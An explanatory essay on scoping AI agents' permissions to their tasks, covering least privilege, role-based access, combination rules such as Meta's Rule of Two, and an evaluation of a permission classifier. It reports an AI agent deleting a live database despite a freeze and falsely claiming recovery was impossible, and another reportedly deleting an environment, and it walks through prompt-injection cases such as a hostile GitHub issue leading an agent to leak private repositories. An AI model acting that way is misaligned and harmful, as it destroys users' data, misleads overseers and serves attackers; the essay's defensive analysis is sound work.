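# Task-specific permissions for AI agents and the conflict between deployers and security teams

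## Agents, permissions and the people who set them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and calling tools over several steps. The tools might search a mailbox, edit a file or change a customer's record. What an agent can accomplish or damage with them depends on its permissions, each of which is the right to perform one operation on one resource, such as reading one code repository. Many organisations give an agent a fixed set of permissions when they install it. With task-specific permissions, the organisation instead fits the agent's rights to its current task and changes them when the task changes. The idea is much older than AI agents. Applying it to human employees proved too laborious, so organisations settled for a coarser arrangement, which they are now extending to agents.

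### How a request becomes an action

A language model only produces output, so an agent needs other software to carry out its actions. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the process. The developer's application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with the inputs each one accepts. To use a tool, the model replies with a structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The application runs the operation and sends back the result, which the model reads before it requests another tool or gives a final answer. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation instead, but the model still only requests it.

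*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary case in which a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. That single request can lead the agent to search the user's email, retrieve several messages and write to local storage.

Separate software carries out each action, so an organisation can place a check there that applies regardless of the model's output. The check is usually on a credential (a token, key or password that gives its holder certain permissions). When an agent's tool fetches a file from GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, it presents a token, and GitHub looks up what that token allows. The token doesn't record the task that prompted the call, so a token with a hundred permissions grants all of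 them on every call, even when the call needs only one.

A credential also ties an action to somebody. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes two ways for an agent to receive authority. Under delegation, the agent acts on a user's behalf with rights that come from that user. Otherwise, the organisation gives the agent its own managed identity, much as it might for an overnight backup program.

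An agent can act with permissions delegated by its user or under its own identity, and both approaches have drawbacks. A delegated agent can do no more than its user could, but if it uses the user's login, the records won't show which of them took an action. Giving the agent its own identity makes the records clearer, but somebody must then decide from scratch what it may do, and an employee with few rights may end up directing an agent with many.

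Teams often leave this choice unsettled. If something then goes wrong, according to Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026), the logs may show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the action or under what role. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity, with a documented purpose and a named human owner. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, but bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. This would distinguish the agent from its user while still showing for whom it acted.

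### Least privilege and the job description

The standard rule for how many permissions a credential should carry is least privilege, which holds that programs and users should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule dates from 1975, when the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

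Their main reason was to limit damage from accidents and errors, so the principle applies even when there is no attacker. They added that fewer privileged programs would interact, and that fewer programs would need auditing after a misuse. In one of their examples, an airline's booking staff can make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names they can supply, while boarding staff can also print the list of everyone on a flight. The airline might withhold the list from booking staff so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

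Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that changing permissions while a system runs is much harder than setting them once, especially when running programs request the changes. If an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it, letting that person finish may expose sensitive information, but cutting them off at once may wreck their work.

Most large organisations came to read "the job" as a person's occupation. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) formalised this approach. An administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as doctor, nurse and pharmacist in a hospital, and assigns people to the roles. A pharmacist may dispense drugs, and a doctor may prescribe them but cannot pass that right on to a nurse.

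The central rule of the model fits on one line:

exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s))

Here s is a user and t is a transaction, which Ferraiolo and Kuhn define as a procedure together with the data it touches. AR(s) is the user's active role, and TA gives the set of transactions that the organisation has authorised for that role. A user can execute a transaction only if it belongs to that set. Membership of the set does not guarantee permission, because Ferraiolo and Kuhn note that an organisation may add further restrictions, for example for a trainee who holds the role of supervisor. The original model therefore allowed narrower limits within a role, though few organisations could practically set them for every task.

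Roles were appealing because they simplified administration. NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC* explains that without roles, administrators usually write a separate list of permissions for each user, which is costly and error-prone. With roles, they add a newcomer to an existing role, swap one role for another when someone changes jobs, and remove people who leave from all their roles. The permissions within each role change slowly. By 2010, most users in enterprises of 500 or more people worked under role-based access control, and the research firm RTI International estimated that NIST's work on it had saved industry $1.1 billion.

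Advocates of role-based access control presented it as a way to achieve least privilege. A 1995 NIST bulletin, *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control*, contrasts it with less precise systems, in which people may hold more privileges than they need because it is difficult to tailor access to each person. Roles reduce that excess, but they match permissions to occupations rather than to individual tasks, so a doctor keeps the right to prescribe while looking up an appointment. Security specialists use the term "standing access" for permissions that are held all the time, whether or not the current task uses them.

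*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes permissions per role as a compromise that organisations accepted because setting access per task was infeasible for people. An administrator would have had to work out what each task required and change the employee's access to match, many times a day for every employee.

The remaining surplus can be very large. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis, in which identities on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows over-privileged. They suggest that organisations tolerate this surplus because people never use most of their excess authority.

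### Why agents strain the settlement

Many enterprises now provision an agent as they would an employee's computer. According to Noyan, they fix its credentials at deployment and include everything the employee's role might ever need. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), an earlier paper by Noyan, describes two agents in an engineering department that receive the same permissions, although one summarises a README (the short text file that introduces a software project) and the other debugs a failure in a live system. Some agents have no department because they run without an employee behind them. For these, Noyan proposes a separate limit attached to the agent's own service identity.

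The larger difference between agents and human engineers is who can predict what they will do. Engineers also move between small tasks and dangerous ones, so variety alone would not upset an arrangement that has worked tolerably for thirty years.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An app on Android, Google's phone operating system, generally does a fixed set of things. Its developer can list the permissions it needs, the user can see the list at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check that the app needs them. An agent, by contrast, is given only a request in ordinary language. Nobody has written a program for the particular task, so there is no code to analyse and no programmer to draw up an access policy.

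In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on a numbered issue in GitLab, another site for storing and discussing code, to say that the work is done. The agent needs permission to open that issue and write in its comment box, but nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. Nobody could have drawn up either set of permissions before the user typed the request. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, add that an agent's plan also changes as new facts and clarifications arrive, so policies written by hand and never updated soon become inadequate.

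The other source of strain is that agents summarising emails or web pages read text from strangers, some of which may be hostile. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in this text to redirect the agent from the user's task. Some writers call this form indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from an attacker typing into the system directly. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so.

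The title refers to an older attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by making the database treat everything entered in the form as data, never as a command. Language models have no such separation, because they predict the next piece of text from everything they are given, including both the user's request and the candidate's CV. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and advises them to limit what the system can do if an attack succeeds. An attacker who redirects an agent can do, at most, what they could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

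Developers also cannot build agents that ignore every instruction they come across, because tool documentation is full of instructions that an agent has to follow. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that properly widens its task after finding that one issue depends on another. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents lack good ways to establish where an instruction came from.

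None of this makes the 1975 principle obsolete. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) keeps the classical principles but restates them for "subjects that write their own behavior", and calls for permissions based on the task instead of the tool. Noyan also sees an opportunity, because an agent's task arrives as text that a machine can read, whereas an employee's next task may exist only in the employee's head. Software might therefore do the re-provisioning that was too laborious for administrators.

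### One token, forty tools

Parkinson and colleagues give an example small enough to follow throughout. A developer connects a coding assistant to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard by which agents discover and call tools. The developer logs in with an older kind of GitHub token whose broad setting covers repositories in general. The assistant can now use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can reach.

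The developer asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools in that repository alone. If the developer has access to 50 repositories, the token allows roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and the task uses two of them. The count is rough because not every tool acts on a single repository.

In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs reported that a malicious instruction in a public repository could exploit an agent's excess permissions, steering it into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. Parkinson and colleagues note that a newer kind of GitHub token, restricted to reading one repository, would have prevented this. But the developer's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may concern a different repository. With such narrow tokens, the developer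 would have to issue a new credential for each request, and organisations adopted roles to avoid that work.

### Deployers and security teams

Two parties help set an agent's permissions. The deployer is the developer, team or business unit that puts the agent to use and benefits from its work. Deployers choose the agent's purpose, connect its tools and are responsible for getting the work done. In organisations that follow Microsoft's advice, the agent's named owner also handles approvals and responds to incidents the agent causes. The deployer may or may not be the user who states each task.

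The security team is responsible for limiting harm to the organisation's systems and data, and usually reports to a chief information security officer (CISO). It works for the whole organisation, like the security administrator Ferraiolo and Kuhn described, who enforces policy on the organisation's behalf because the organisation, rather than the individual employee, often owns the information. Agents add to the team's duties. In David C's view, security teams and risk owners have to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains even after they have installed every available product.

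In the GitHub example, the developer is both the deployer and the user, and can create the broad token without involving anyone else. If the developer works for a company, its security team is responsible for the private repositories that the token also gives access to.

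## What least privilege requires of an agent

In the GitHub example, the developer's token allowed about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and the task used two. Two sets make the mismatch exact. For a task t, let M(t) be the minimum set of permissions that the task needs, and let G(t) be the set that the agent holds while working on it. Then:

over-grants = G(t) − M(t)

under-grants = M(t) − G(t)

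An over-grant is a permission that the agent has but the task does not need, and an under-grant is one that the task needs but the agent lacks. The broad token produced about 1,998 over-grants and no under-grants. A token that covered only the wrong repository would have produced both.

Least privilege requires an agent to have every permission its task needs and no others. An agent with no permissions therefore violates the principle if its task needs any. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026), a study of how the design of permission screens affects agents' choices, counts refusing necessary access as a violation. If a task involves several groups of permissions, the agent has to choose the minimum the task needs in every group.

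In principle, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* prefers granting too few permissions to granting too many, because extra permissions give an attacker more to exploit, while missing ones only make the task fail. In live use, however, missing permissions interrupt people's work, and Noyan expects organisations to err towards granting low-risk permissions and refusing high-risk ones.

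Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, turned the distinction into a scoring method for defences, meaning any software layer that decides whether a tool call may run. They offer the defence some calls that a task needs and others that it does not. Under-provision is the share of needed calls that the defence refuses. Over-privilege leakage measures the opposite error, weighted by harm:

leakage = weight of unnecessary calls allowed ÷ weight of all unnecessary calls offered

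A reversible read of the user's own data has a weight of 1, and a reversible action that affects someone else has a weight of 3. An irreversible action has a weight of 9 if it affects only the user and 27 if it involves money or another person. Suppose a defence blocks nine unnecessary reads of the user's data but allows one unnecessary payment. Although it has allowed only one unnecessary call in ten, its weighted leakage is 27/36, or 75%. Neither leakage nor under-provision is very informative alone, since a defence can eliminate leakage by refusing every call and under-provision by allowing every call.

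Least privilege assumes that somebody can tell what a task needs. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test this for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The test removes one action, keeps the rest of the procedure, and checks whether the result still meets the user's goal. If it does, the action was unnecessary. In one example, a skill analyses a code repository and sends a report to an outside address. Sending the report is appropriate if the user asked for it, but excessive if the user wanted only a local summary of risky changes.

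Their definition requires an action to be both necessary for the task and within the authority that the request conveys. A developer might ask an agent to fix a failing build without touching the shared settings. If the fault lies in those settings, changing them is necessary for the repair but outside that authority, and the agent should go back to the developer.

### When several minimum sets would do

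M(t) may not be unique. Suppose one GitHub tool lists issues, another searches them, and either could supply the text for the developer's summary. There are then two minimum sets, each with one of the tools. An agent that holds both tools has an over-grant, but the definition does not determine which tool is the excess one.

The same problem arises when the agent's route is fixed, because online services offer permissions in bundles. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) studied the bundles that Google and Microsoft publish. In Xu's terms, a grant's footprint is the set of operations it allows. A grant is sufficient if its footprint covers the task, and minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own.

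One of Xu's tasks is to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Two grants are minimal for this task. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including changing BigQuery data. The other, Google's read-only credential, allows 565 operations across 27 services. A company worried about damage would choose the read-only credential, while one worried about leaks might choose the grant that covers fewer operations and services.

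Xu found no single minimum set of permissions for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's business services. The rate depended on how the program logged in. For Google, it was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the companies' own tables of operations, so the rates for agents' actual work could be higher or lower.

Ranking the candidate permissions by risk often doesn't identify the least privileged one. Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. For one task, the minimal choices are a permission that reaches 355 operations and one that reaches 11, and Microsoft puts both at level 4. Xu also compared grants by the number of operations and writes, the services reached and the administrative powers included. For 28.7% of the pairs of Google grants with no natural order, two of these measures ranked the grants in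 opposite orders.

Somebody therefore has to decide which harm matters most before "least privilege" has a definite meaning. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Even a minimal grant can allow far more than the task needs. In the BigQuery case, the agent only needs to read some metadata, but the narrower of the two bundles allows 286 operations. An organisation that wants tighter permissions than the vendor offers has to add its own checks.

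### Five levels of restriction

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists five levels at which authorization checks can apply: the tools an agent can see, the calls it makes, the arguments in those calls, the data it gets back, and the authority it passes to other agents.

The simplest measure is to hide tools. The developer's assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the issues, so the application could leave the other 38 or so off the list it sends to the model. This removes every tool that can write. But each remaining tool still works in all 50 repositories, which leaves about 100 combinations of tool and repository when the task needs only two. The token also keeps all its permissions, so any route to GitHub that bypasses the list is as dangerous as before.

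Least privilege at the level of individual calls means that the software checks, at each step, whether the agent needs the tool at that point. Once the assistant has fetched every open issue, it can write the summary without contacting GitHub again, so a further read request is suspicious. The software cannot make this judgement from the token alone, because the token does not record the task.

Arguments are the inputs an agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as a repository name. Requiring that name to match the user's request reduces the GitHub example to the two combinations the task needs. In other tasks, the argument is the only difference between a proper call and a harmful one. Sharma and colleagues describe an agent that reads a landlord's notice and raises the user's standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has planted text in the notice to make the agent redirect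 a different standing payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a defence that checks only tool names must allow both or refuse both.

A call with the right arguments can still return more than the task requires. An agent summarising issues needs their text, but not a password that somebody has pasted into one of them. In August 2025 GitHub (2025) described a check that scans the inputs and outputs of agents' tool calls for secrets such as access tokens. It covered only calls involving public repositories, though GitHub offered a paid product for private ones. Such a check catches credentials but would not detect a confidential sales plan.

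The last level matters when an agent hands part of its work to another agent. If the assistant starts a sub-agent for each issue, the sub-agent needs the text of that issue and perhaps no access to GitHub. Surapani and colleagues describe what can happen without such limits. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the restriction to read-only access. The sub-agent has a valid credential for payments, and the bank's software cannot detect that the instruction came from a stranger's email.

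### Permissions that are dangerous together

Checks at all five levels can still approve every step of a theft. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. A company might allow either action alone, but together they can leak the file's contents. In a less obvious example, a personal assistant combines a calendar, location records, emails and contacts and infers a relationship that no single source reveals.

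A list of single permissions cannot express this danger, so organisations also need to forbid agents from holding or using certain permissions together, even when each is acceptable alone. The best-known example comes from the programmer Simon Willison, whose *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it to the attacker.

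People can easily assemble the trifecta because many tools supply more than one part of it. An email tool reads private messages, and anyone can send it text. Almost any tool that contacts the web can send data out, even by loading an image or showing the user a link to click. Willison distrusts products marketed as detecting attacks, since one that stops 95% of them still fails against an attacker who keeps trying. He advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely.

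Meta built on this idea four months later. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) holds that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised, which usually means a person approves its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third element because it also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, so the rule addresses sabotage as well as theft.

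Meta's main example is an email assistant that summarises messages and sends replies. Its developers can restrict it to mail from trusted senders, which removes A, or run it in a test environment without real data, which removes B. To remove C, they can let it write only to trusted recipients or require a person to check each draft. An agent may also change its configuration during a session. For example, it might first browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

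The order matters, because withdrawing a permission does not erase what an agent has already read. Parkinson and colleagues build this into a formal rule. Each permission carries properties such as "untrusted input", and a session accumulates the properties of every permission that the agent has held since it began, including those it has given up. If P is a forbidden set of properties, Π the set that the session has accumulated and r the properties of the permission that the agent now requests, the system refuses whenever

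P ⊆ Π ∪ r

The system refuses a new permission if it would complete the forbidden set. An agent that has read a private repository and then released its access still counts as holding private data until the system discards the agent's context, the text that the model works from. Parkinson and colleagues call this an approximation because it cannot track data that the agent has passed to an unrelated user or program.

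Rules that forbid combinations of permissions catch different faults from rules that limit an agent to the minimum its task needs. An agent that can read every private file in a company satisfies the Rule of Two if it receives no untrusted inputs and cannot communicate externally, even if its task needs only a few of those files. Meta therefore describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it.

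### Moving private code into a public repository

The opposite conflict arises when the minimum permissions for a task form a forbidden combination. Suppose an outsider reports a problem in a company's public repository, and a developer asks the agent to fix it by copying in a function from the company's private repository. The agent needs to read one private file, read one public issue and write to the public repository. The task requires each of these permissions, but together they give the agent private data, a stranger's text and a way to send data outside the company.

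Willison's advice would rule the task out for an agent. Invariant Labs, the security company that reported the GitHub weakness, responded by recommending a policy that limits an agent to one repository per session. That policy would also block the copy, even if the agent never read the outsider's report, so it would deny the agent permissions it needs for a legitimate request.

The Rule of Two gives the developer more options. The developer could describe the problem to the agent and keep it away from the public issues, so that it reads only files written by colleagues. Meta suggests a similar filter, based on who wrote each piece of data, for agents that work on internal code. If the agent has to read the outsider's report, a person can approve the change before it is published. Approval is more useful if the reviewer sees the exact lines that will become public, since a request to "write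 to the repository" looks the same whether the agent is publishing a harmless function or a customer list.

Another option is to divide the work between two sessions. The first reads the private file, sees no untrusted text and produces a patch, which is a file listing the proposed changes. The developer then checks the patch, which is essential because the first agent could have put something else in it. The developer gives the checked patch to a fresh session that can read the public issues and write to the public repository but cannot reach anything private. A hostile issue might still corrupt the published code, but the only company material it could expose is a function that the developer has already agreed to publish.

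None of these arrangements determines whether the developer is entitled to publish the company's code. The minimum set of permissions depends on the request, and the organisation may reserve the right to request publication.

### Excess authority and bad judgement in three incidents

An agent that does damage may have held a permission its task did not need, or misused one it did need. Many incidents involve both an unnecessary permission and a poor decision by the model. To determine whether the unnecessary permission mattered, investigators can ask whether the same decision would have caused the same damage if the agent had held only the permissions its task required.

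The GitHub case clearly passes this test. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reports a May 2025 demonstration. Its researchers used repositories they had set up themselves, and no real victim lost data. They placed a hostile issue in a public repository and asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent then read the user's private repositories and put what it found, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America, into a public pull request.

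The model should not have followed a stranger's instruction. But the user had asked only about issues in one public repository, and as Parkinson and colleagues note, a token that could read only that repository would have prevented the leak. Invariant Labs stresses that the flaw was not in GitHub's server code, so GitHub could not fix it alone. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces the kind of policy it recommends, but the argument for narrower access does not depend on that product.

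The second case had no attacker. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing what they want, deleted the live database of an app for SaaStr, a community for software founders. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings. After the deletion, the agent wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

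The agent showed poor judgement when it ignored the freeze and misreported the chances of recovery. It also had too much access. Replit used one database for both development and live data, so an agent doing development work could delete customers' records. SaaStr, which had not realised this, calls it the biggest issue. The freeze was only text in the conversation and did not remove any of the agent's permissions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and live use. Replit's documentation now describes an agent that reads live data through a read-only copy. That would have prevented the deletion, but it would not have made the agent's report about recovery more accurate.

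The facts of the third case are partly in dispute. According to TechTarget, the Financial Times reported on 19 February 2026 that Amazon's own AI tools had triggered at least two outages. The main allegation, which GeekWire attributes to four unnamed people, is that in mid-December 2025 engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let an agent called Kiro make changes to a system. Kiro allegedly decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI resolve the issue without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

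Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service, which customers use to track spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. In another statement, quoted by The Stack, Amazon said an engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". It denied that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

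The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. The newspaper's sources described what the agent did, while Amazon explained how someone's access settings made it possible. Amazon admitted that the access was too broad, but its published statement does not address the agent's reported decision to delete the environment, so the charge of bad judgement rests on anonymous sources. Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in blaming the settings, but it is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. It has since required peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access for agents.

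### Harm within the minimum set

Noyan argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential that it never receives, however capable it becomes. But it can still misuse the permissions it does receive. An assistant asked to fix a failing build needs, at minimum, permission to change code, which it can use to introduce a new fault. An agent that adjusts a rent payment has to be able to change the amount, so it could enter the wrong one. Software that checks the arguments the agent submits might catch the error, but only if it already has the correct amount.

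Permissions can only be tightened so far before the agent can't do its task. An agent that writes to customers needs to send emails, and no permission can allow considerate replies while blocking insulting ones. Meta likewise warns that an agent can follow the Rule of Two and still make mistakes or give false information after an injection. The developer's assistant has to read issues that strangers wrote, even if it has only two read-only tools in one repository. A hostile issue could no longer make it publish anything, but could still lead it to leave a serious bug out of the summary.

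## Computing permissions from the role and the task

To give an agent a minimum set of permissions, somebody or something has to work out what its task needs before it starts. Noyan argues that software can now do this, and built a system to test the idea. The argument runs as follows:

1. Organisations gave up on permissions for each task because setting them took too much human labour.
2. An agent's task arrives as text.
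3. A program can predict from this text which permissions the task needs.
4. The text is complete, and no attacker has tampered with it.
5. Organisations can therefore set permissions for each task at an acceptable cost.

Noyan argues for the claims about labour, text and prediction. The design assumes that the text is complete and honest, and Noyan concedes that this is sometimes false.

Labour seems to have been the main obstacle, because the idea was already available. Thomas and Sandhu published a family of models for task-based authorisation in 1997, five years after Ferraiolo and Kuhn's paper on roles. Recent papers such as *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) still cite their models. Automation removes only part of the labour, because software can decide each request but people still have to list the permissions,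 rank them by risk and write down what each role may do.

The claim that tasks arrive as text is most accurate when a person types a request. Noyan's design paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, leaves fully autonomous agents out of its threat model because they have no employee's role to inherit. Sub-agents also receive their tasks as text, but from another agent. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to set its sub-agents' permissions. In one case, the model had to judge a reported boundary change from satellite images, survey data and legal documents, and it gave its image, survey and legal analysts only the tools and files each needed. Noyan's design would not let an agent set permissions, because a compromised agent could invent reasons for needing all of them.

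The text also has to reach the system that issues the credential. AGNTCY, a project that develops open infrastructure for agents, points out in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that the usual procedure for granting tokens does not tie their authority to a task's objective or lifetime. An organisation therefore needs an extra component that reads the request and obtains matching credentials.

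### Three filters on each request

Noyan's system passes every request through three filters. The first looks up the user's department and returns what Noyan calls the role ceiling, the most permissions an agent working for that department may ever hold. This step involves no prediction, so every task in a department gets the same ceiling.

Next, a classifier reads the request and predicts which permissions it needs. It gives each permission a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system grants the permission only if the score reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on the permission's risk. A setting of 0.8/0.6/0.4, for example, requires a score of at least 0.8 for the riskiest permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the safest. The classifier is separate from the agent, and the agent cannot contest its predictions or declare which permissions it needs.

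The last filter applies rules against forbidden combinations, such as reading the company database while making web requests. If the set still contains both halves of a forbidden pair, the rule removes one of them. In symbols, for a task t from department d:

granted(t) = F(L(d) ∩ K(t))

L(d) is the department's outer limit, K(t) is the classifier's prediction, and F removes one member of each forbidden pair. Suppose an engineer asks for a summary of a page in Confluence, a program for company documentation. The engineering limit allows 13 permissions, but the classifier should pick only the permission to read Confluence, so the agent would receive only that one.

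The three filters have different weaknesses. The outer limit cannot distinguish between tasks, and the combination rules are crude. The classifier is the most precise, but an attacker who can alter the request can fool it. Even then, the agent cannot receive permissions outside its department's outer limit or in a forbidden combination.

### Six hundred requests to a fictional company

To test the design, Noyan had a language model write 600 requests from employees of TechCorp, an invented software company with six departments: Engineering, Security, Finance, Customer Success, Legal and Compliance, and Data and Analytics. The model received the company's policy but not the list of permissions, so that it would write what employees might plausibly ask. Its instructions also called for production incidents, end-of-quarter rushes and occasional typos. In a separate pass, a model labelled each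 request with the minimum permissions it required, and these labels served as the correct answers.

There are 15 possible permissions, each corresponding to a credential that a company could actually issue. Four high-risk permissions, including reading the database and opening a pull request, have a weight of 3. Eight have a weight of 2. The remaining three, including reading a file that the user has uploaded, have a weight of 1. Granting everything therefore scores:

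(4 × 3) + (8 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 31

One reviewer relabelled 60 of the tasks without seeing the model's answers, then settled the disagreements. The reviewer attributed ten disagreements to human error and eight to the model, and found two ambiguous. The model's labels exactly matched the corrected labels for 85% of the tasks. Most of the remaining errors were permissions the model had left out, so a classifier that correctly grants one of them is penalized for over-granting.

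The exercise also showed how much human work remains. The first draft of the departments' outer limits conflicted with the generated tasks in 46 places. Engineers, for example, had no right to read email, although they routinely receive it from outside. Noyan widened some limits and clarified the policy elsewhere, which reduced the conflicts to three. A real company would have to make such corrections too, and make more whenever its work changed. Noyan corrected the limits before testing the system on tasks from the same generator, but a company would discover many of the mistakes when tasks failed.

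### How much the filters removed

Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and kept the other 100 for testing. The outer limits alone reduced the average weight of an agent's permissions from the baseline of 31 to 22.35, or by 27.9%. Adding the classifier reduced it to 4.85, or by 84.4% from the baseline. By count, the average task kept 11.45 of the 15 permissions under the outer limits alone and 2.39 with the classifier added.

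The baseline makes both results look better than they are, because a company that already uses roles does not grant everything to everyone. For such a company, the relevant figure is the 17.5 that the classifier removes from the 22.35 left by the outer limits. This is still a large reduction, at 78.3%.

However, the measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a useless system that granted nothing would score 100%. The 84.4% therefore has to be read alongside the 23% of test tasks in which the agent lacked at least one permission it needed. The classifier caused most of these failures, while the outer limits caused failures in 2% of the test tasks.

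The published figures also allow an estimate of what a flawless system would score. After the filters, an average weight of 4.85 remains, of which 0.53 is over-grants and 4.32 is permissions that the tasks need. The 23 tasks with under-grants each needed at least one more permission, with a weight of at least 1, which adds at least 0.23 to the average. The tasks therefore need at least 4.55, so a system that granted exactly what they need would remove at most 26.45, or 85.3%. Any system that scored 90% on this test would have to be refusing necessary permissions. The system's 84.4% looks nearly perfect only because its over-grants, which lower the score, are offset by its under-grants, which raise it.

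Noyan goes too far in writing that a mechanism which eliminates 85% of the weighted total has effectively closed 85% of the security risk. The figure measures permissions removed, and an attacker may need only one of those that remain. It also depends heavily on the weights. *Ajar*, the scoring method described earlier, weights its worst actions 27 times as heavily as its mildest, while Noyan's ratio is 3 to 1. Surapani and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed criteria for judging least-privilege mechanisms. They want evaluations to report wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

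### Six settings and a missed standard

The main classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Training it for this job took about 14 minutes on one modest graphics processor. Noyan compared it with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which received the list of permissions and six worked examples but no special training.

The table gives results at six settings. "Excess" is the average weight of over-grants per task, and "under-grants" is the share of tasks that lacked a needed permission. Precision is the share of grants that were correct, averaged across the 15 permissions.

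| Thresholds (high/medium/low risk) | RoBERTa excess | RoBERTa under-grants | RoBERTa precision | Haiku excess | Haiku under-grants | Haiku precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/0.3/0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 0.832 | 2.88 | 10% | 0.697 |
| 0.6/0.4/0.2 | 0.72 | 18% | 0.885 | 1.26 | 11% | 0.816 |
| 0.5 for all | 0.65 | 22% | 0.898 | 1.12 | 11% | 0.848 |
| 0.7/0.5/0.3 | 0.63 | 21% | 0.897 | 1.12 | 11% | 0.842 |
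| 0.8/0.6/0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.915 | 0.91 | 14% | 0.865 |
| 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 27% | 0.941 | 0.67 | 22% | 0.895 |

Before running the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for using such a system to block actions in a real company: under-grants in fewer than 10% of tasks, and precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both. RoBERTa reached the required precision twice, but with under-grants in 21% and 27% of tasks. Haiku never reached 0.90, and its lowest rate of under-grants, exactly 10%, came with a precision of 0.697. Deployers and security teams would probably choose different rows of the table.

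These rates are rough estimates because the test had only 100 tasks. An observed rate of 11% has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 19%. Haiku's under-grant rate might therefore meet the standard in a larger trial, but its precision would still be too low.

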